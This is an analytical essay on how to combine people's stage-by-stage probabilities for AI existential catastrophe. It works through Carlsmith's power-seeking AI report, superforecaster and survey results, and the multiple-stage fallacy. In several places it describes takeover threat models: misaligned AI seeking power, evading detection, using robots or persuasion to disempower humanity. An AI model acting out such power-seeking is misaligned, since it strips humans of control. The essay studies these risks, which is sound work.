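The choice between 47% and 2.6% depends on why Aida is lower than Bjorn at every stage. If the stages were independent and each person were equally likely to be higher at any one of them, the same person would be higher at all six only once in 32 times. The commenter who invented the example therefore thought that the pattern would come from a difference in how the two see the world. If so, learning that Bjorn was wrong about one stage should reduce our trust in his other answers.

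*What are the odds?* (2025) argues that more layers of protection make an accident less likely only if the layers fail independently. An analyst who counts four layers may really have two if some of them fail together. With a 10% chance of failure per layer, four independent layers all fail once in 10,000 times, and two both fail once in 100. Somebody who knows which safeguards would fail together builds that knowledge into their conditional probabilities. Mixing in answers from somebody who expects the safeguards to fail separately loses that knowledge, so in that case each person's answers should be kept together.

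The other possibility is that Aida is cheerful and Bjorn is gloomy, and each one's temperament pushes all of their answers in the same direction. The covariance between their answers then reflects their temperaments and provides no information about AI. Suppose the evidence supports 32.5% for takeover and 50% for death given takeover, and Ines and Jonas miss these figures in opposite directions because of their temperaments. The product of their averages, 16.25%, is then right, and the average of their joint probabilities, 24.5%, is too high. If they are instead describing two equally likely ways the world could be, 24.5% is right, even though their four answers are the same.

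Another participant in the debate similarly favored scrambling the answers if the pattern comes from errors in reasoning, and keeping each person's answers together if the pattern reflects how the stages are connected. Bates called the possible correlation between stages the strongest objection to the essay's method, but knew of no strong theoretical case that any particular stages were closely linked.

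If the first stage happened, the chance that the other five follow would depend heavily on how the answers are related across stages. If Aida's and Bjorn's answers stand for two rival pictures of the world, the first stage happening is strong evidence for Bjorn's. The weight on Bjorn rises from 50% to 91%, and the chance that the other five stages follow is 86%. If the answers are unrelated from one stage to the next, we learn nothing from the first stage about whom to believe on the others, and the chance is 5%. Someone who finds 5% far too low after such news shouldn't freely mix Aida's answers on some stages with Bjorn's on others. If 86% seems far too high to them instead, they probably think that at least part of the gap between Aida and Bjorn is temperament.

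## What happened when answers to a six-stage argument were recombined

Several groups of people have answered the kind of questions that inspired the invented example of Aida and Bjorn. All of them worked from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report, which splits the route to an AI catastrophe into six stages. Many gave a probability for every stage, so a reader can compare what each person believes with the result of combining answers from different people.

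### Carlsmith's stages and his later estimates

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would do for them. He calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Each of his probabilities is for events by 2070 and assumes all the earlier stages have happened.

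| Stage | Carlsmith's probability | All stages so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
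| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He doubts the second stage because collections of specialized programs might do the work instead of systems that plan. He doubts the fourth because he expects weaker systems to misbehave first and give people a warning, and because companies have strong reasons to avoid such an expensive mistake. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of losing control of the world.

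Carlsmith put little weight on the exact total. Using low values at every stage gave about 1%, using high values gave about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip a stage, for example if somebody builds an APS system out of scientific curiosity even though there is no strong incentive to. The product is therefore a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he was writing about. In an appendix he tried a three-stage version, 65% × 35% × 20%, which gives 4.6%. He considered this a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six stages.

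In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his total was now above 10%, without giving new numbers for the stages. Modest increases at several stages could produce a change of that size. If the first five probabilities rose to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product would be 10.4%. Raising only the third stage, from 40% to 80%, would give 10.3%. Anyone who now takes a single stage from the 2021 report may therefore be using a number Carlsmith no longer holds, and can't tell from his published total which numbers he has changed.

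Carlsmith's most recent statement is even vaguer, with no deadline or breakdown. In November 2025, shortly before starting a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's AI, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He added that working through the most promising plan he could find for building superintelligence safely had made him more pessimistic.

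### The reviewers' answers

Twelve reviewers of the 2021 report gave probabilities, and nine of them answered for all six stages. With Carlsmith's own answers, the public table has ten complete rows. Here are five of them, with the average of all ten at the bottom. The last column is the overall probability each person stated, which didn't have to equal the product of their answers for the six stages.

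| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Own product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| An anonymous reviewer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
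| **Average of all ten** | 62% | 69% | 51% | 58% | 52% | 85% | 10.6% | 12.7% |

Multiplying each person's six answers together and then averaging the ten results gives 10.6%. Multiplying the six stage averages in the bottom row gives 5.6%. This second figure is the average product over all million ways of picking one person's answer for each stage, and only ten of those combinations take all six answers from the same person.

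Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose estimates are above average at every stage, account for about 70% of the 10.6% average of the individual products. Leaving out Kokotajlo lowers that average to 6.9% and the product of the averages to 4.2%. The gap between the two figures doesn't depend entirely on one reviewer, but both figures depend heavily on who was asked.

Multiplying medians overstates the risk instead. The median of the ten individual products is 4.3%, but the six stage medians multiply to 8.9%. One low answer makes a person's whole product small, and several reviewers gave low answers at different stages. The anonymous reviewer in the table, for example, is above average at three stages but gives only a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage. Such answers have little effect on the stage medians, so they barely change the product. The same sixty answers therefore make the risk look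 half as large as it should when the reader multiplies averages, and twice as large as it should when the reader multiplies medians.

These calculations leave out three reviewers who didn't give six separate answers. Nate Soares gave an 85% chance of APS systems, a 95% chance that alignment is hard if they arrive, and a 95% chance of catastrophe if both hold, which multiply to about 77%. David Wallace gave no probability for the sixth stage and put the total at 2%. A second anonymous reviewer skipped the third stage and put the total below 0.001%. Adding their totals to the ten products raises the average from 10.6% to 14.2%, and adding Soares alone raises it to 16.6%. Including Soares in the stage averages would require inventing some of his answers. Requiring six answers can therefore exclude people who think the argument has the wrong number of stages.

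Kokotajlo's stated total of 65% is well above the product of his answers to the six stages, which is about 44%. For the other nine people, the stated total and the product are within a percentage point of each other. Kokotajlo's total may include catastrophes that skip a stage, and he also worried that splitting an argument into stages pushes people's answers down. The table doesn't show how much either contributes to the 21-point gap. Lifland gave separate estimates of 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and about 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

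Carlsmith gives a good reason for keeping each person's answers together. His stages are imprecise, so two people who disagree about one may be interpreting it differently, as Carla and Dev did with takeover. A single person can stick to one interpretation throughout. Carlsmith thinks the overall probability that humanity is permanently disempowered by 2070 is less ambiguous, so people's totals may be easier to compare than their estimates for each stage.

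### Superforecasters on the same six stages

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that organizes superforecasters, to review the report. The forecasters first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. They could revise their answers one last time in May 2023.

| Stage | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
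|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product of the six** | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| **Stated probability of the whole** | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' medians for the six stages multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%, about five times as high. Part of the gap may come from combining medians, which needn't obey the chain rule. The forecasters may also have given higher answers when they considered the whole argument directly. Readers can't easily check these explanations because the public spreadsheet of individual answers dates from the first round, before the discussion, and its medians differ from those of May 2023. One forecaster in that spreadsheet gave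 two sets of answers, based on two definitions of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged the two sets so that they wouldn't distort the median.

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three stages and much lower ones to the last three. On their medians, the first three stages have a 42% chance of all being true, compared with 21% on Carlsmith's numbers. If those stages are true, the last three have a 0.5% chance of all being true on the superforecasters' medians and a 25% chance on Carlsmith's numbers. A reader might trust the superforecasters on technology and incentives, and Carlsmith on what misaligned AI would do. Multiplying the superforecasters' 42% by Carlsmith's 25% gives 10.3%, which is twice Carlsmith's own total and ten times the superforecasters'. The opposite choice gives 21% × 0.5%, or 0.1%, which is lower than any figure in the last two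 rows of the table.

Both choices sound sensible, but their results differ by a factor of about a hundred. The superforecasters may have accepted the third stage so readily because they counted milder difficulties, which would also explain why they rarely expected it to end in disaster. If so, the 10.3% figure comes from applying Carlsmith's pessimism about serious alignment failures to many cases he wouldn't have counted as serious failures.

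Some of the disagreement is about ethics rather than forecasting. Carlsmith regards the sixth stage, whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, as substantially an ethical question, and he felt less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the original reviewers, had given this stage 50%, arguing that AI systems' values might be only subtly wrong, or even better than ours. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with Carlsmith's 95% would raise their product from 0.2% to 0.5%, even though their view of what will happen would be the same.

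Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI. They gave a 40% chance that it arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 2.4% that both happen. This could be consistent with their 1% estimate, since it covers 130 more years and doesn't require Carlsmith's six stages.

A careless reader could easily multiply the 6% by 80% instead and get 4.8%, because 80% was the group's probability for "advanced AI" by 2070 in the other set of questions. An APS system has to beat the best humans only at some powerful tasks, so it can exist without AGI, and the 80% is formally compatible with the 40% for AGI. Carlsmith wondered whether the difference in definitions was large enough to explain the gap. Whether or not it was, the 6% applies only if AGI arrives, so the 80% is the wrong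 number to multiply it by.

The exercise made Carlsmith somewhat more skeptical of his own view, but he didn't change it much. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust superforecasters on questions so far in the future.

### Forty-two people in 5,000 combinations

In these cases, a reader recombines people's answers afterwards. Bates, whose method the example of Aida and Bjorn was meant to challenge, recombined answers deliberately. In 2022 Bates surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong, the EA Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten for an essay contest, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. The Future Fund, a grantmaker, held the contest because it wanted to know whether its estimates of AI risk were wrong.

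The questions followed Carlsmith's stages but had no 2070 deadline, and the calculation assumed that AGI would be invented. A new stage separated AI that escapes human control from AI that people deliberately use to destroy humanity. Because of these changes, the totals are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

Mixing the respondents' answers gave Bates 5,000 artificial forecasts. The method comes from a 2018 paper on why we see no alien civilizations, in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord drew each factor at random from the published estimates. Under the essay, a commenter suggested comparing these artificial forecasts with the respondents' own products, and Bates worked those out too:

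| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage from a random respondent | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The essay's headline figure is 1.6%, about a tenth of the 17.3% that the respondents' own answers give on average. Mixing the answers explains the smaller part of this drop, lowering the arithmetic mean from 17.3% to 9.6%, a factor of 1.8. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean then lowers the estimate from 9.6% to 1.6%, a factor of six. The Future Fund had named 3% as an estimate low enough to change its plans considerably. The mixed answers fall below that threshold only with the geometric mean, since their arithmetic mean is still well above it.

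### Whether most possible worlds are safe

The essay's central claim is that the risk from out-of-control AI is more likely than not below 3%, because about half of the artificial forecasts fall below that. Bates considered this more important than the choice of mean. In about 5% of the forecasts, the risk is 50% or more.

The low forecasts are so common because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of the first five is 10% instead, the product after five stages is 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% at the last stage can't raise it. Bates thinks people overlook this because good and bad days cancel out in most of life, as when a factory that makes few widgets on Monday catches up on Tuesday.

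The arithmetic is correct, and it explains why the typical artificial forecast is much lower than the average one. But several commenters objected that someone who has to act needs the average, as in the bet with the button. One of them pointed out that the essay's headline figure can't be the overall probability, because the essay's own distribution gives a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, which is more than the headline figure.

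Bates answered with an example in which a real estate agent tells a buyer that houses in the neighborhood have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that an electrician called Smith wired some of them so badly that their risk is 50%, while the others have a risk of 1%. The buyer's house therefore has a risk of either 50% or 1%, not 10%. It makes sense for the buyer to find out who did the wiring, then sell the house if it was Smith and stop worrying if it wasn't.

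That is good advice for the buyer, but an insurer who can't find out who did the wiring still has to charge for a 10% risk. For the average risk to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18 of every hundred houses. Those houses will have about nine fires a year, and the others about one. The geometric mean of the odds for the hundred houses corresponds to a risk of 2.3%, so an insurer who used that figure to set premiums would collect enough to cover about two fires but would have to pay for ten.

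Bates is right that finding out which kind of world we live in could be very valuable, and that a single number doesn't show this. Until somebody finds out, though, the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean. If the 5,000 forecasts were equally likely worlds, the probability would be 9.6%.

These worlds are strange, however, because they are random combinations of opinions, most of which nobody in the survey holds, whereas the builder knows of two kinds of wiring. The essay acknowledges that it relies on the survey to represent reality. One commenter also doubted that funders could work out what to do from Bates's distribution, even if they accepted it. Suppose a quarter of experts think that building safe AI will be easy and the rest think it nearly impossible. That could mean that the difficulty is already fixed, and safety work will hardly change anything. It could also mean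 that safety is easy for rich, careful companies and hopeless for everyone else, in which case influencing who builds AI would be very useful.

### How much the mixing mattered

Bates had admitted in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". When the commenter who came up with the Aida and Bjorn example raised this problem, Bates offered two pieces of evidence that the results would hold despite correlation. The first was a table of correlations between respondents' answers at different stages. The answers were more correlated than chance would produce, but the correlations mostly involved the stage about how hard alignment is. The commenter found this reassuring. The second was a shorter version of the argument that merged stages people might find hard to separate. It produced fewer extremely low forecasts, but the geometric mean hardly changed.

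Neither of these shows that the arithmetic mean is safe, because weak correlations can add up to a large error over six stages. In an invented example, the answers at each stage average 60% with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, and the correlation between any two stages is only 0.25. Each pair of stages then raises the average product by about 0.25 × (27/60)², or 5%. Six stages make fifteen pairs, which together raise it by about three quarters, before counting any effects that involve three or more stages. That is close to the increase from 9.6% to 17.3%.

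The comparison with people's own products is a much better test, though it isn't exact because some respondents left questions blank. Bates concluded from it that the method might be lowering the result by about 50%, and thought this acceptable when the risk is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. But for anyone who wants to know what these 42 people believe, a known error that removes nearly half of the answer is hard to ignore, especially since keeping each person's answers together avoids it without any drawback.

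In both the survey and the reviewers' table, mixing the answers lowered the arithmetic mean by a little under half. The two results aren't fully independent, since both come from people interested in AI risk who answered versions of the same questions. But they suggest that in this community, people who are pessimistic about one stage tend to be pessimistic about the others.

### Filling in the parts from the total

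Most public figures have given only a total, which leaves a reader nothing to recombine. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, wanted to compare such people's views within an economic model, so they made up the missing parts. Their breakdown has four probabilities:

- p₁, that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than humans arrives
- p₂, that it takes over the important decisions, if it arrives
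- p₃, that its goals conflict with human flourishing, if it takes over
- p₄, that it can't correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong, if they were right at first

The last two give two routes to extinction or permanent disempowerment, so

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

As far as they knew, no one had asked experts for these four numbers. They therefore chose values that roughly reproduce well-known people's totals, and warned readers not to attribute the values to those people. Three of their scenarios come out between 15% and 20%:

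| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Whose total it is meant to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | Yoshua Bengio |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | Dario Amodei |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | Elon Musk |

The warning is necessary because infinitely many sets of four numbers produce the same total. Multiplying the first two columns gives the chance of a takeover, 25% in the first scenario and 80% in the third. The chance of doom given a takeover is p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄, or 75% in the first and 19% in the third. A reader who multiplies the 80% from the third scenario by the 75% from the first gets a 60% chance of doom. Multiplying the 25% from the first by the 19% from the third gives about 5%.

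"Takeover" also has an unusually broad meaning in this model. Growiec and Prettner include cases in which people willingly hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster. The best outcome in their model, a world of enormous wealth, requires a takeover by AI with the right goals. Multiplying the 80% by Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction would therefore apply an estimate for hostile seizures of power to a scenario in which most takeovers go well. Growiec and Prettner also chose the 80% themselves to fit Musk's total, so it isn't his estimate.

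## Evidence that multi-stage estimates come out too low

Kokotajlo worried about a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016. People commit this fallacy when they list stages that must all happen before some outcome, give each a moderate probability, and conclude from the small product that the outcome is very unlikely. Multiplying a takeover estimate by a fatality estimate is the same procedure with two stages.

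### How the probability gets lost

Yudkowsky describes three errors. The first is failing to update. The chain rule requires the probability of each stage given that every earlier stage has happened, but people tend to estimate it for the world as they expect it to be. Even someone who knows the rule will find it hard to imagine how much their views would change after several unlikely events. Second, people overlook other routes to the outcome, so they include stages that aren't strictly necessary. Third, they avoid probabilities near 100%, which lowers the product further with every stage they add.

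Avoiding high probabilities makes a multi-stage estimate lower than the person's actual beliefs imply. For example, someone might believe each stage is 95% likely given the earlier ones, but report 80% to avoid sounding overconfident.

| Number of stages | Product at 95% each | Product at 80% each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 64% |
| 6 | 74% | 26% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |

With six stages, someone who thinks the outcome will probably happen ends up forecasting that it probably won't. With two stages, the error is smaller but still considerable. Reporting less extreme probabilities than one believes lowers the product only if the believed probabilities are high, since someone who believes 5% and reports 20% makes the product too high.

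If the conditional probabilities are right, the chain rule gives the same product however many stages the argument is divided into. When a stage with a 50% chance is split in two, the new probabilities must multiply to 50%, as they do if each is about 71%. Someone who assigns 50% to each new stage halves the total estimate without any new evidence.

### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on a reference site, lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to get through: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each stage, and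 multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%.

On its own, this is weak evidence against the method, since Yudkowsky picked the forecast because it had gone wrong. If forecasters make fifty independent, perfectly calibrated predictions of 2%, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the events happens. A critic looking for an embarrassing example would therefore probably find one even if the method were sound.

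Once Trump had passed the first four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him about 75%. Arbital argues that a low starting probability may have been reasonable, and that Silver more likely erred in thinking that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have at most a 50% chance at each of the other two.

A simple model shows how someone could have doubted Trump's chances at first and still changed their mind quickly. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with about a 46% chance of passing each stage. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, as in Silver's forecast. But his chance of passing all six is 6%, about four times the 1.6% you get by multiplying six 50% chances. After he passes four stages, the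 chance that he is a strong candidate has risen from 10% to 63%, and his chance of passing the last two is 59%.

Trump's survival through the early stages was a reason to raise his odds in the later ones, both because it showed that he was stronger than expected and because it made those stages easier. According to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, by January 2016 he had lasted long enough that the nomination rules tilted the race in his favor.

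The comparison with the markets isn't perfect, though. By March traders knew how Trump had passed the four stages, including his margins and opponents, whereas a forecast made in August has to average over all the ways he might have passed them. If a quarter of those ways would have left him with a 75% chance and the rest with about 8%, the average would be 25%, and Silver's numbers would have been consistent with the markets. But it's hard to see why a candidate who had survived four stages would usually have only an 8% chance.

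Silver had already raised his estimate to about 5% by September 2015, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*. He later wrote "We didn't just get unlucky", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, and admitted that his early forecasts hadn't come from a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses Silver's view that he should have started at 10% to 12%. With six equal stages, reaching that total would take about 70% per stage instead of 50%. So a fairly modest error at each stage can make the total six or seven times too low.

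Leaving out routes that skip a stage played a smaller part. Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention, so he had no sixth stage to pass. Removing that stage would raise the estimate only from 1.6% to 3.1%.

### Kaufman's defense

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death through cryonics can one day be revived. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional, since each was the chance of a particular failure if none of the earlier ones had happened. He had said so in a footnote, which Yudkowsky may have missed.

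Kaufman gives an example of conditioning. Cryonics could fail if simulating a revived person's mind costs too much. He thought this fairly unlikely, because a world advanced enough for this to matter would probably have very cheap and powerful computers. He thought physically reviving a body had less than a 0.1% chance of success, and that the other suggested routes were even more far-fetched. He also denied having been a motivated skeptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up.

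But he agreed that it is really hard to imagine having already seen several surprising things happen, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post used Kaufman's estimates to show how much this difficulty could matter. They implied only about a 3% chance that everything went well up to and including keeping somebody frozen. If it did, there would probably be an explanation, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and that would also make it more likely that someone eventually develops revival technology. The commenter thought that nobody could adjust about thirty probabilities for every explanation of this sort.

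Kaufman also admitted that an early version had so many categories of "other" failures that they added up to 75%. He fixed this, and still thinks working through the steps is better than guessing the total, partly because it counteracts people's tendency to be too optimistic about plans. Businesses use the same approach to estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers, and he says these estimates do pretty well, though he gives no figures. But businesses can observe how many people complete each step, so their success doesn't tell us much about guesses for stages of an AI takeover that have never happened.

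Kaufman reasonably asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing. Two examples chosen by a critic can show that an error is possible, but not how often people make it.

### Which error matters most for AI

Missing routes are probably not the main problem for Carlsmith's argument. Almost any scenario in which AI permanently disempowers humanity involves very capable systems and enormous damage, so it includes several of his stages. In replies to Nate Soares, Carlsmith said he didn't think catastrophes that skip a stage made up close to half of the probability. If he is right, including them would less than double his total.

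Failing to update on earlier stages could cause a larger error. People rely on general beliefs that affect their estimates for several stages. For example, someone who doubts that AI abilities will ever jump suddenly might give low probabilities both to alignment being hard and to AI gaining control. If asked to assume that alignment turned out to be hard, they may not reconsider their doubt about sudden jumps, even though it led them to expect otherwise. Their probability that AI gains control would then be too low.

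When early predictions come true, you also have reason to update without understanding what went wrong. If a colleague predicts four unlikely events in order and the first three happen, you should take the fourth prediction more seriously, even if you don't know how they do it. Soares makes the same point about lists of stages in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. If the first one or two stages come true, the process that produced the list probably has some predictive value, so the conditional probabilities of the later stages should be much higher than they look today.

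Carlsmith agreed, and wanted to work out which common causes could link the stages. His candidates included a very fast rise in AI abilities, general incompetence in society's response, and Yudkowsky being right about things in general. But he saw no obvious reason why the difficulty of alignment would depend on when people build advanced AI or how well governments respond. If two stages are unrelated, learning that one has happened is no reason to change the estimate for the other.

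### Whether survival also needs many things to go right

Soares had a broader worry that Carlsmith's 5% mostly reflected the format of the argument. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at every stage will give each one a probability near 50%, so the overall estimate for n stages drifts toward 1 in 2^n. That is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them.

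Carlsmith's estimates count against this. His three-stage version gives a slightly lower total than his six-stage one, whereas halving the number of stages should have raised the total about eightfold if the format determined the answer. He was, however, used to thinking in six stages by then. Soares also tried both formats. His quick, off-the-cuff answers to the six stages multiply to 69%, compared with 77% for the three-stage version, and he said his real estimate was higher than either. The six-stage figure is lower, as he predicted, but this is only one person's result.

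Carlsmith had also tried turning the argument around and asking for the probability that each stage would not happen. This gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which matches the original 5%. Soares replied that it didn't address his objection, because any one of those failures would be enough to save humanity. With six chances to be saved, each at 50%, the probability of survival comes out at 63 in 64. He thought Carlsmith should instead consider an argument in which survival needs several things to go right, for example:

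- People have at least 20 years to prepare.
- The technical problem of alignment is pretty easy.
- Researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently.

Someone might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said the numbers weren't his. The example shows that the same modest uncertainty can make either survival or catastrophe look unlikely, depending on which outcome someone splits into stages.

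Carlsmith's answer was that humanity might survive without all three. If its chance of surviving were still 30% when at least one of them failed, and it certainly survived when all three held, the total would be

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30 = 46%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages leading to an outcome gives a lower bound on that outcome's probability. Someone who accepts both Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and this example's 22.5% for survival still has more than 70% left to assign, and neither list of stages determines how to divide it between the two outcomes.

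Eli Lifland made a related objection in a review of Carlsmith's report, using an analogy with board games, where players look for positions from which they can expect to win. The equivalent for AI is a state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland thought that asking whether a particular AI causes a catastrophe makes people forget how many developers there might be. For example, if 20 developers each have an independent 10% chance of deploying a disastrous system, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Many people would be reluctant to give an estimate that high, even if they accepted the 10%.

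However, the 88% depends on the developers being independent. If they all use the same safety method, and it works for all of them or for none, the chance of disaster falls back to 10%. Carlsmith accepted that reaching a state where no one deploys such systems is important. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

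Carlsmith also defended using stages. Some claims do require many things to happen, such as a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Treating that as a single claim would hide how unlikely it is. Carlsmith thinks the skill lies in choosing only enough stages to capture the separate things that have to happen, and in making any common cause its own stage. In Trump's case, a forecaster could have asked directly whether Trump was a really effective campaigner. Carlsmith considers three stages close to the minimum for AI: it arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and die. Reasonable people can be uncertain about each of these for different reasons.

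### A dispute over five stages

More recently, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought their near-certainty of disaster was unjustified and listed five things that could prevent it. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed.

| What could prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Chance of disaster still remaining |
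|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI can't kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and he considers even this an insane risk to take. His argument has the form that Soares objected to, because it relies on several ways we could be saved that seem independent. If there were five and each had a 50% chance of working, the remaining risk would be 3.1%, close to his 2.6%.

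Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, saying he was explicitly assuming that the other safeguards had failed. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, disagreed in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Harms argues that someone can believe they are conditioning on the earlier stages without doing so. The way to check is to ask whether the reasons given for each later stage would still hold after the earlier failures.

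The case for better alignment methods does badly on this test. Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for the second 70% include shaping AI systems' drives through reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the behavior trainers want, and training in many different environments. But this stage only matters if ordinary training has already failed, and ordinary training uses both of these methods. Harms suggests merging the two stages into a single 91% chance that people solve alignment one way or another, which is easier to judge than two separate figures of 70%.

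An example with invented numbers shows how much the overlap could matter. Suppose alignment has a two-thirds chance of being easy. If it is easy, ordinary training and better methods each have a 95% chance of working. If it is hard, each has a 20% chance. Ordinary training then has a 70% chance of working overall, which matches Bentham's Bulldog's estimate. But if it fails, alignment is probably hard, and better methods have only a 28% chance of working. Using 28% instead of 70% for better methods raises the total risk from 2.6% to 6.2%.

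That may be too harsh on Bentham's Bulldog, who has other reasons for optimism. For instance, he expects AI to help with alignment research for years before it becomes dangerous, which could still happen if ordinary training failed. Harms also added a correction after a reader suggested that "RLHF" (training on human feedback) in the review meant ordinary alignment methods in general. Harms accepted that this could undermine much of his criticism of the first 70%. But the broader reading makes the overlap worse, because if more methods have already failed, fewer are left for the next stage.

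The case for a shutdown after a near miss is less clear. By this point, people have built superintelligence even though they could have banned it, and their alignment methods have failed. Both are bad signs for how the world will react. Bentham's Bulldog expects an AI to attempt something terrible before it is strong enough to succeed, and thinks people would respond as they did to nuclear power after Chernobyl. Harms points out that countries still run nuclear plants and are building more, and thinks that governments frightened by an AI disaster might well start a race to build their own.

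Harms then lists five things that have to go right: the AI does something scary, people notice, they unite against it, they win, and they keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each has an 80% chance, multiplying them gives 33%, well below the 60% in the table. But this is the method Harms criticizes. The five steps are linked, since an event scary enough to unite the world would be hard to miss and would make a lasting ban easier, so the 33% is no more reliable than the 60%.

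For the last stage, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an AI might need experiments it couldn't carry out in secret, or that no cheap technology for killing everyone exists. The first reason weakens if the earlier safeguards have failed, because an AI needs secrecy only if somebody would stop it. This stage assumes that people either saw no warning signs or didn't act on the ones they saw. The second reason holds up better, because the laws of physics don't depend on how governments respond. Harms answers that an AI could use ordinary robots with guns, or persuade people to hand over control.

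If we keep the 28% for better methods, lower the chance of a shutdown to 40%, and lower the chance that AI can't win to 10%, the estimate rises to about 10%, which is four times the original but still far from certain doom. Bentham's Bulldog can therefore still reject near-certainty, even though Harms is right that the later stages reuse reasons from the earlier ones.

Harms also lists routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out. A single rogue AI could threaten everyone even if the vast majority of AIs were aligned, humans could gradually lose control through economic competition, and people could use an obedient AI to do something horrific. Bentham's Bulldog had put the chance of AI causing extinction or disempowerment by other routes at about 8%, three times his 2.6% for misaligned AI, so quoting only the 2.6% leaves out most of the risk he sees.

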